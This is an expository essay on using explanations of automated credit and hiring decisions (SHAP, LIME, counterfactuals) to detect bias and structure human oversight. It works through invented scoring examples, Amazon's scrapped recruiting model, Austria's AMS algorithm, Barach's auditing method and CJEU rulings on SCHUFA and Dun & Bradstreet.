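# Using explanations of automated decisions to find bias and to decide when a person should decide

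## How automated decisions are explained, and what bias and human control mean

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, alone or with a human taking part. Banks use such software to score loan applicants, and employers use it to rank or reject job applicants. The result is often just a number or a refusal, so neither the applicant nor the employee who passes it on can tell how the software reached it. Computer scientists have therefore developed methods for producing explanations, which describe why a system gave a particular result or how it reaches results in general.

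Supporters of these methods make two claims that matter for credit and hiring. The first is that explanations expose bias, because anyone who can see the reasons for a refusal can see whether sex, race or age was among them. The second is that explanations help determine which decisions a person should make, because they show where the software has relied on something odd or left something out. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness. They found the literature very optimistic but often vague about how an explanation would make anything fairer.

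### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a lender computes a credit score with this formula (the formula and all its numbers are invented):

score = 600 + 2 × years at current address + 40 if the applicant owns a home − 15 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone with 620 points or more. An applicant who has lived at the same address for two years, rents, and has missed one payment gets 600 + 4 + 0 − 15 = 589, so the lender refuses the loan.

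This model is simple enough to read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that readable models should replace unreadable ones wherever the stakes are high. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors but predicts no better than three rules about age and past crimes. Rudin makes this argument mostly for data in a table of meaningful inputs, which describes a credit file well but probably not the free text of a résumé as well.

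Many lenders and employers nonetheless use models that outsiders cannot read, because they are too complicated or because the vendor keeps them secret. Someone then has to explain the decisions from outside the model.

Feature attribution does this by giving each input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, starts from the average score of all applicants. It then fills in the facts about one applicant, one fact at a time, and records how the expected score moves. In a complicated model the size of each move depends on which facts came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. (The rule comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players.) The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. For a score that only adds up weighted inputs, like the lender's,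 and for inputs that are statistically independent of one another, the whole procedure shrinks to one line:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

If the average applicant has spent 8 years at one address and has 0.5 missed payments, and 60% of applicants own a home, the average score is 632.5.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 2 | 2 | 8 | −12 |
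| Owns a home | 40 | 0 | 0.6 | −24 |
| Missed payments | −15 | 1 | 0.5 | −7.5 |

The contributions sum to −43.5, which is the whole gap between 589 and 632.5. Renting did the most damage.

The assumption that inputs are independent is restrictive, though. Home owners presumably move less often than renters, so renting is already evidence of a short stay, and part of the −12 could just as well be attributed to renting. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation for complicated models. The number of combinations of inputs doubles with every added input and passes a million at twenty, so practical software uses samples.

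*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a slightly older method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of one case, with some features switched off, and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves near that case and can be quite wrong elsewhere.

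Ribeiro and colleagues also made a good case that explanations expose hidden faults. They took a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on messages not used in training. The accuracy figure gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were atheist.

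SHAP and LIME can explain the same decision differently, because LIME's usual settings do not reproduce SHAP's numbers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, found that no method was best in every setting. A lender who chooses a method by its reputation may therefore give out explanations that sound right but are inaccurate, and applicants or auditors may rely on them.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. For the invented applicant, owning a home would have changed the result by bringing the score to 629 points, while a clean payment record would have brought it only to 604. Time at the same address would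 have changed the result on its own only after seventeen and a half years, but ten years combined with a clean record would also have been enough, at exactly 620 points.

With an unreadable model a computer has to search for such cases. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's result for the altered input, y′ is the result the applicant wanted, and d measures how far the altered input is from the applicant's real data x. The search raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to y′. The choice of d strongly affects which altered input the search finds. In a test on law-school records, a distance that ignored the different scales of grades and exam scores produced a counterfactual student with a grade average of −1.6, a problem that rescaling fixed.

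An attribution is easy to misread as a counterfactual. The refused applicant fell 31 points short, and owning a home instead of renting would have added 40, enough for approval. Renting contributed only −24 because that figure compares the applicant with the average applicant, and 60% of applicants own homes. A reader who took 24 points as the gain from owning a home would wrongly conclude that owning one would not have been enough.

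Language models, which now screen some job applications, offer a different kind of explanation. They can give stated reasons, or written justifications for their own answers. These are more pleasant to read than a column of numbers, but in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) warns that stated reasons can be unreliable even when the answer is correct.

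An auditor needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the result. Rudin argues that any after-the-fact explanation of an unreadable model must be unfaithful somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. The explanation may also predict the same results using different inputs from the model's. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, included race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. The explanation "because they are black" would then match the predictions but misdescribe how COMPAS calculated them. Whether such a program treats black defendants fairly is a separate question that the explanation does not settle.

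### Bias in one decision and bias across groups

Race, like sex, age and disability, is a protected characteristic, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on it. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, and counterfactuals are well suited to detecting it. In *ReasonX* (2026), if changing only a sensitive input changes the result, that is initial evidence of discrimination and should be investigated further.

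Wachter and colleagues found evidence of this sort in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each student, they searched for changes to the inputs that would produce an average prediction. The results for black students changed their race to white, along with their marks, but the results for white students never changed their race. This shows that race affected the predictions. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the ways the result depends on the input.

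The invented lender would pass every test of this kind, since its formula contains no protected characteristic. But suppose that 70% of one group of applicants own homes and only 40% of another. (If the first group makes up two thirds of all applicants, the overall share is still 60%.) Home ownership alone then creates an average gap of 0.3 × 40 = 12 points between the groups. No single applicant's explanation shows this gap, because a renter gets −24 and an owner gets +16 whichever group they belong to. Both numbers are fully faithful to the formula. The gap appears only when someone averages these contributions by group, which gives +4 for the first group and −8 for the second.

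Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, states the general rule that an input's share of the gap between two groups in a linear score is its weight times the difference between the group averages. Barach prefers to compare applicants with the favoured group rather than with the average applicant. Renting lowers the score by 40 points compared with a home owner and by 24 compared with the average applicant, but the gap between the groups is 12 points either way.

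An explanation can show what drove a decision about one applicant from that applicant's file. Finding out how groups fare takes many decisions, and someone has to know which group each applicant belongs to and count the outcomes. Even Wachter and colleagues, who want every applicant to get an explanation, think large-scale statistics are likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

The lender's home-ownership rule may have a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking rule harms one protected group more than others. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Suppose every applicant has eight years at one address and one missed payment. Owners then score 641 and get the loan, while renters score 601 and do not. Each group's approval rate therefore equals its ownership rate, which is 70% for one group and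 40% for the other, giving an impact ratio of 0.57. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, known in the United States as the four-fifths rule.

American employment law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which is intentional. According to a 2026 article in the National Law Review, disparate impact can be unlawful without proof of intent, and statistical comparisons of group outcomes can be used in either kind of case. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion declaring the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission unconstitutional. The commission enforces federal employment discrimination law, and its guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule. The opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still be liable, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a note to clients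 from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The commission also planned to rescind the part of its guidelines that interprets the law, with final action projected for November 2026, but in July the National Law Review reported that there was no final rule yet.

In the invented example home ownership works as a proxy, an input that is not a protected characteristic but correlates with one and can stand in for it. An explanation can help to find a proxy if the reader brings the right knowledge. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, imagine a bank that refuses a customer partly for having no real-estate loan. That looks neutral until one knows that past discrimination left women with less property than men. (Fahimi and colleagues would call this a bias in society that the system reproduces, as opposed to one that the system creates.)

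*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a stricter definition, meant to avoid relying on the reader's judgement. It defines an explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination if the explanation leaves out the protected trait but all the real people it fits share that trait. This would include a condition that only men meet, but not renting, since both groups contain renters. Such partial overlap is probably more common in credit.

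Deck and colleagues point out that an attribution score close to zero for sex or race is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal group outcomes, because other inputs may carry the same information and SHAP and LIME do not account for such correlations. Companies can also choose or build explanations that make an unfair model look fair, a practice called fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats this as a risk of all after-the-fact explanations, even when no one intends to deceive. On that view, an auditor who cannot see how a model works cannot reliably use explanations to certify that it is fair.

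Barach tries to connect individual decisions to bias against a group. The method replaces an applicant's protected traits and their proxies with the values of the favoured group, scores the applicant again, and flags the decision if the result changes. On US census records, with high income standing in for success in a job application, a reviewer who followed the flags would find 55% of the harmed applicants by checking 5% of the decisions, compared with 6% if the reviewer chose cases by group membership. The flags could therefore help decide which cases a person should review, but the figures overstate how well the method works, because "harmed" here means that the same rescoring turns a rejection into an acceptance. The auditor also has to list the proxies in advance. Correcting the flagged decisions still left the groups unequal, because inputs that Barach had counted as merit partly reflected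 the protected traits.

### Three degrees of human involvement

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop a system's decisions. With no oversight, the software refuses a loan and sends the letter. With some oversight, the software decides, and a person reviews the decision and can overturn it. With the most oversight, a person decides and the software only advises. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after looking at a computer's assessment of the customer.

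The difference between fully and partly automated decisions is less clear in practice than on paper. An employee without the time, context or skill to disagree may approve the computer's proposal without questioning it, so Zuiderveen Borgesius sees much the same risk of discrimination whether or not a person takes part. It helps to identify the key decision maker, the person or system whose judgement determines the result in practice, regardless of who signs the decision.

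Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people, with some exceptions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision, although a bank employee formally granted or refused the loan. According to Barot, the employees followed the score so consistently that their part in the decision was not meaningful.

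Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Barot describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Those who saw a computer's recommendation did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the computer alone. When the recommendation was wrong, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who did not. Deference to machines may not explain this. In another study, bad advice swayed doctors whether they believed it came from a computer or a colleague, so perhaps people rely on any advice they receive before making up their minds.

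The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In Barot's example, about forecasting which songs would succeed, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even though these were wrong up to twice as often.

Neither failing has much to do with fairness, but a person can also add bias. In a laboratory experiment that imitated COMPAS, participants saw a risk score for each defendant and then gave their own estimate. Their estimates were less accurate than the score alone, they could not tell how well they or the algorithm were doing, and they made the algorithm's bias worse.

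Rudin gives an example of how seeing inside a system would help a person know when to step in. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. If the model were readable, a judge would see at once that the factor was missing. The claim that explanations help people decide when to step in is most convincing in cases like this, where the explanation shows what the software left out and someone who knows the missing fact has a reason to depart from the score.

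The timing of the computer's advice also matters a good deal. Barot compares several arrangements and favours those in which the person forms a view before seeing the computer's advice, or in which the person and the computer decide separately and a third party settles any disagreement. Another option is to let software choose which cases go to a person. That avoids the problem of people trusting the advice too much or too little, but it leaves the choice to another automated system. In Barot's view, it would not meet the requirements of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act without further layers of human intervention.

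## Amazon's recruiting model and the search for stand-ins for gender

In 2014 Amazon began building software to pick the best applicants from their résumés. According to someone who knew the project, the company wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. This account comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five anonymous sources.

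A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés and gave each new candidate between one and five stars. They looked for patterns in ten years of applications, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". A skill that nearly every applicant lists does not help to tell applicants apart, so the models presumably relied on differences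 in wording instead.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models could still have found other ways to sort candidates unfairly. By the start of 2017 executives had lost hope in the project and disbanded the team. Bias against women was only one of the reasons. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random. (Later papers sometimes give other dates. Fahimi and colleagues write that Amazon introduced the tool in 2018, which is when Reuters revealed it.)

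It is unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. An early version of Dastin's report, which Arab News (2018) carried under the same headline, does not include Amazon's denial.

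Dastin does not explain how the engineers found the problem. They cannot have used SHAP or LIME, which were both published after 2015. The case is therefore weak evidence that such methods expose bias, but it is a good example of what they would need to find.

### Three kinds of bias and two refusal letters

Fahimi and colleagues based one of their two main examples on Amazon's tool. They want people who receive an explanation to work out whether a bias comes from the system or from society, because they think changing the system can fix only bias that comes from the system. The recipient first checks whether the explanation shows that the system relied on a protected characteristic or a proxy for one. If it did, the recipient asks whether that use deviates from reality and, if so, whether structural inequality caused the deviation.

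The questions about reality and inequality come from the mathematician Paola Lopez. *Bias does not equal bias* (Lopez, 2021) uses them to distinguish three kinds of bias. Its main example is an algorithm that the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, announced in 2018. The algorithm estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work from the records of earlier job seekers. It put people with a chance of at least 66% in a high group and people below 25% in a low group. The AMS planned to give most of its support to the group in between, because it expected people with high chances to find work without help and people with low chances not to find work even with help.

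Being a woman lowered the estimate, and so did being over 30, having a disability, caring for children or lacking EU citizenship. Someone with one of these characteristics might stay in the middle group, but having several could move them into the low group, whose members the AMS planned to hand over to outside agencies.

Lopez finds all three kinds of bias in this system:

- Technical bias means that the data misrepresent reality for reasons that have nothing to do with inequality. The Austrian model had learned from the labour market before COVID-19, so its predictions no longer fitted the market during the pandemic.
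- Socio-technical bias means that the data misrepresent reality because of structural inequality. The AMS database allowed only "male" and "female" as entries, although Austrian law recognises other genders.
- Societal bias means that the data are accurate and the reality is unequal. Women in Austria did find work less often than otherwise identical men, and the model's lower estimates for them reflected this.

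"Structural inequality" here covers only the characteristics that national discrimination law protects, so poverty does not count.

In Lopez's view, better data or a better model could in principle repair technical and socio-technical bias, but not societal bias. Removing sex from the Austrian model would make its predictions less accurate and would not change how employers treat women. Lopez would instead change how the AMS uses the predictions. If it first helped the people with the lowest estimated chances, it would give women more help instead of less, using the same predictions.

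The AMS never used the tool nationwide because Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, a few months before the planned launch. In September 2025 a court ruled that the tool was lawful because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the algorithm, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that by then the AMS had deleted all the data and did not intend to revive the project. It is unknown whether the advisers would have used their authority more than the bank employees did in the SCHUFA case.

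Fahimi and colleagues apply their questions to two invented refusal letters. Each letter gives the three inputs that mattered most according to SHAP. In one, a technology company turns down a job applicant because she has less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and cannot program in Java. In the other, a bank refuses a customer a loan because their oldest checking account is ten years old and they have four credit cards and no real-estate loan.

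The college obviously reveals the applicant's sex, since only women attended it. The missing mortgage, the less obvious proxy mentioned earlier, is a weak one because many men have no mortgage either. The strict definition of proxy discrimination described earlier would cover the college but not the missing mortgage.

Fahimi and colleagues classify the model's use of the college as socio-technical bias. The law requires that sex not affect who gets a job, and a model trained mostly on men's résumés departs from that standard. The company can withdraw the system and retrain it on balanced data, for example by adding synthetic résumés. The applicant may also be able to use the letter in court. Under EU law, evidence that suggests discrimination can require the employer to prove there was none.

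They classify the missing loan as societal bias. In their view, having a real-estate loan is a legitimate sign of financial reliability and using it breaks no law, so the score accurately reflects a society in which women own less. Their proposed remedy is political action to change who owns property. They also suggest that applicants share their letters with civil-society organisations, since few have the knowledge or money to pursue either kind of case alone.

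### Can only one of these biases be repaired?

Fahimi and colleagues admit that the two kinds of bias are not clearly distinct and that the hiring example could be either. Lopez similarly admits that the Austrian gender entry could count as an accurate picture of a society that mostly treats gender as binary.

Fahimi and colleagues use "reality" inconsistently. For the hiring letter, they compare the model with how employers ought to treat people under the law, but for the credit letter, they compare it with how borrowers actually behave. Amazon's data were also accurate by the factual standard, since most of its applicants really were men, so the bias would be societal. If the legal standard applied to the credit letter, the question would be whether a lender may use a criterion that puts women at a disadvantage. Fahimi and colleagues answer yes with very little argument, and they acknowledge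 that their work needs more legal expertise.

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose two tests that make the legal question under EU law more precise. One is for "proxy capacity", roughly whether an input can stand in for a protected characteristic, and the other is for "proxy use", whether the system uses it that way. The college clearly has proxy capacity. For the missing loan, someone would have to find out whether it improves the predictions because it is related to repayment or because it is related to sex, which a list of the three most important inputs cannot show.

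The hiring bias is also probably hard to repair. Amazon neutralised the terms it knew about but could not rule out bias from others. Retraining on balanced data is more thorough than editing words, but someone has to write the additional résumés and decide which of them count as successful. An explanation might not reveal much of the problem either. If a hundred words each lowered an applicant's score by a tenth of a point, together they would lower it by ten points, but none of them would appear in a letter that gave three reasons.

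A lender may well be able to do something about the missing loan by looking for a model that performs equally well with less disparate impact. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) sets out a procedure by which a firm can show that it has searched enough, in response to sceptics who object that such a search could go on forever. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), one threshold that recurs in practice is accuracy within one or two percentage points of the existing model's.

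The invented lender from the previous section could stop awarding 40 points for home ownership. Applicants with the same address history and payment record would then all get the same score. If the lender also lowered its cut-off enough to approve them, the impact ratio among them would rise from 0.57 to 1. One group would still own fewer homes, but the lender would no longer refuse its members loans for that reason. The lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by making this change. If the loss is small, the bias came at least partly from how the lender chose to design the system.

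Auditors can also check whether a credit model mirrors reality by comparing its predictions with actual repayments. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, describes a model that was miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match real ones. Adding race and gender to the model would correct this but violate US fair-lending law.

Borrowers may also be better at spotting proxies than the credit letter suggests. Fahimi and colleagues modelled that letter on an online tool from SCHUFA, whose new score uses twelve criteria. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that neither age nor sex is among them. Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new score from March to May 2026. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), customers object that having no loans counts against them, and one customer, who needed no research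 to recognise a proxy for age, points out that a criterion based on the age of the oldest credit card discriminates against the young. A proxy for sex is probably harder to recognise, and vzbv warns that its cases cannot show how common such problems are because it chose striking ones.

### Checking whether the proxy changed the decision

The rejected job applicant would probably want to know something that her letter leaves out, which is whether she would have got the interview if she had gone to a different college. Barach's auditing method, mentioned earlier, is meant to answer this for every applicant. It works as follows:

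1. The software scores the applicant, x, and a copy, x′, that has the favoured group's protected characteristics and known proxies. The shift is Δ = s(x) − s(x′), where s is the score, and a negative shift means that the protected inputs lowered the applicant's score.
2. It flags the decision if one score passes the cut-off and the other does not.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum to the system's scores and uses the weights to list how much each protected input contributed.
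4. It sorts the flagged decisions by the size of the shift, so that a person can review the largest ones first, and reports the impact ratio for each group.

The auditor needs only two scores per applicant and does not have to see inside the system. (Researchers who swap the names on résumés to test language models rely on the same idea.)

Unlike a list of important inputs, the method takes the cut-off into account. Suppose applicants need 50 points to get an interview. Anna scores 20 and would score 35 without the proxies, while Beth scores 48 and would score 52. A list of inputs would make Anna's case look worse, because the proxies lower her score by 15 points and Beth's by 4, but only Beth would have got an interview without them.

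An earlier version of Barach's method had this flaw. It ranked decisions by how much of the explanation consisted of protected inputs, and it put a changed decision above an unchanged one only 26.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Ranking by the size of the shift did so 96.3% of the time. But ranking by closeness to the cut-off did so 88.3% of the time, so much of the improvement could come from knowing which decisions were close.

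Without access to a commercial hiring system, Barach trained two models as substitutes. One used the census records mentioned earlier to predict who earned more than $50,000. Its inputs were education, working hours and type of employer, along with sex, race and whether the person was at least forty. The other used COMPAS records, with a low-risk rating as the good outcome and race as the protected characteristic.

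| | Census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Favourable decisions | 12.8% | 60.5% |
| Decisions that changed on rescoring | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Rejections that became acceptances | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Impact ratio by sex, before and after correction | 0.078 → 0.449 | not tested |
| Impact ratio by race, before and after correction | 0.386 → 0.582 | 0.645 → 0.703 |

The census figures look strange. If 8.0% of decisions changed and only 0.90% went from rejection to acceptance, the other 7.1% must have gone from acceptance to rejection. That is more than half of all acceptances, and it should hardly ever happen if the copies really had the most favourable characteristics. Men also scored 7.49 points higher on average than their supposedly favoured copies. Age may be the cause. Barach treats people over forty as disadvantaged, but they probably earn more than younger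 people, so a younger copy would score lower. Whatever the cause, most of the corrections behind the improved impact ratios turned acceptances into rejections.

When human reviewers go through all the decisions in order of the size of the shift, half of the harmed applicants turn up in the first 1% of decisions, compared with 32% when reviewers go by group membership. Finding 80% of them means reading 34% of the decisions, and finding 90% means reading 54%. But since Barach's rescoring defines who was harmed, a reviewer could find every harmed applicant by reading only the 0.90% of decisions that the rescoring turned from rejections into acceptances. The experiment cannot show whether these applicants would have done well in the job.

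The explanations that come with the flags are not entirely faithful. In Barach's worked example, a woman scores 28.1 points and her copy scores 66.3, a difference of about 38 points. The list of reasons attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of 21.5. It omits the other 17 or so points because it is calculated from the simple weighted sum, while the scores come from the real model, which is not linear. The flag would be correct, but a rejected applicant would see little more than half the effect in this list.

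The COMPAS case shows how much an audit depends on which inputs the auditor counts as protected. Black defendants received the good outcome 27 percentage points less often than white defendants, yet replacing their race changed their scores by only 1.21 points on average. Most of the gap must therefore have come through inputs such as age and prior offences, which Barach counts as legitimate. Barach calls this remaining gap a property of the world and not a defect of the audit, much as Fahimi and colleagues say of the missing loan. But the auditor's choice of legitimate inputs partly determined what counted as a property of the world.

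At Amazon, someone would have had to decide whether each of some 50,000 terms was a stand-in for gender. An audit that neutralised "women's" and the names of the two colleges would have flagged any applicant who missed the cut-off because of them. But it would have treated "executed" as a qualification until someone thought to add it to the list of stand-ins.

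## The Austrian customer refused a ten-euro phone contract

A rejected applicant cannot run an audit like Barach's, because she has only her own case and no access to the software. In the EU, though, she can ask how the software reached its result. A woman called CK in the court papers asked this after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which judged her not creditworthy enough.

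Her request relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers had long debated how much this phrase requires a company to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, answered much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

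### An explanation that contradicted the result

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had scored her. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy covered everything it had not already told her. It had told her her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had infringed the GDPR.

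CK had won, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no more information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, rejected her request for enforcement because it found that the company had already done enough. She then took the case to the Vienna Administrative Court.

"Equal weighting" explains very little even when it is true. Suppose an agency converts age, sex and address into points from 0 to 100 and takes the average, and a phone operator accepts anyone with at least 50 (the method and numbers are invented):

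| Factor | Customer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 60 |
| Sex | Female | 45 |
| Address | District A | 36 |
| Average | | 47 |

The operator refuses this customer. The agency could truthfully tell her that all three factors have the same weight, but she would not know that her address earned her the fewest points. She also would not know that the agency gives men 60 points for their sex, which would have raised her score to 52.

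The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including her score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this as a more basic problem and a clear indication that the information was false.

CK could make this point without seeing inside the software. The explanation she received implied a different result from the real one, so it was either wrong or described some other calculation. A vaguer reply without a score might have given her nothing to object to. But an explanation can also imply the right result and still misdescribe how the software reached it, as Rudin suspects ProPublica's model of COMPAS does.

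It is also unclear whether Dun & Bradstreet misinformed her. The CJEU considered that the company might have failed to give her the profile it had made for the phone operator. In that case she could demand the profile, because the right of access covers it. If there were instead two results, the company had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the bad one.

### What the court's expert wanted to see

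The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert asked for the following:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's

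With the first four items, CK could have recalculated her score. The customer in the invented example would learn that every address in her district is worth 36 points and could calculate her score as 47. The list of other scores would let her test whether the agency uses this rule. If another 34-year-old woman from the same district had scored 70, the formula alone could not explain that score.

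The Vienna court thought nothing less would make the company's information verifiable. It feared that without verification, any company could give out false information and the right of access would be useless. But the list contained other people's data, and Dun & Bradstreet wanted to keep the formula secret. The court referred the problem to the CJEU, which put it on hold until it had decided the case about SCHUFA's credit scores.

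### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how its scoring worked, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it had used or how much weight each had. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

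In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was too low. As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on this factual finding. A score that lenders often override might not count as a decision. The legal test is therefore close to a test of who mainly makes the decision, regardless of who signs the refusal.

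The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank could not provide one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling affects much more than explanations, because the CJEU reads Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may make decisions covered by Article 22 only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

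### What the company has to explain

When the CJEU returned to CK's case, it held that she had a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A general account of credit scoring would not be enough, and neither would an account of a calculation that had nothing to do with the refusal. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. (The court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how", but it is not binding.)

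The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so the CJEU ruled out both a bare mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step. It suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, much like the ones Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) also think the court had this type in mind. In the invented example, the agency could tell the customer that an address worth 45 points would have brought her total to 50, enough for the contract.

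Such a statement is far easier to read than the expert's list, but the customer cannot check it. The CJEU did not give CK the full means of verification that the Vienna court thought necessary. Another part of Article 15 lets her check whether the data about her are correct. A court or regulator may have to find out whether the company applied the rule it describes, since they can see material that she cannot.

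This gives companies a reason besides clarity to favour simple explanations. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises its clients to have a simple explanation ready, in the hope of not having to disclose technical details such as algorithms. The advice is sensible and the customer may well benefit, but unless someone asks for the details, nobody will find out whether the simple explanation is faithful.

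### Trade secrets and the German rulings of October 2026

A company that regards some of the information as a trade secret must now hand it over to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law generally barred access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general bar, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. The customer may still get less than she wanted, but the company cannot use secrecy to refuse her all information.

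German courts had to work out what this meant for SCHUFA. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) discussed their decisions shortly before Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, was due to rule. The title means "the principle of ineffectiveness in German SCHUFA case law", presumably a play on the EU principle that national courts must make EU rights effective.

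On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases brought by people who wanted more information about their scores. According to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the court in Dresden must now rehear all four. SCHUFA had given OQ only a rough outline of its scoring. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the company can no longer rely on a blanket claim of trade secrecy and must explain how it weighs each type of data.

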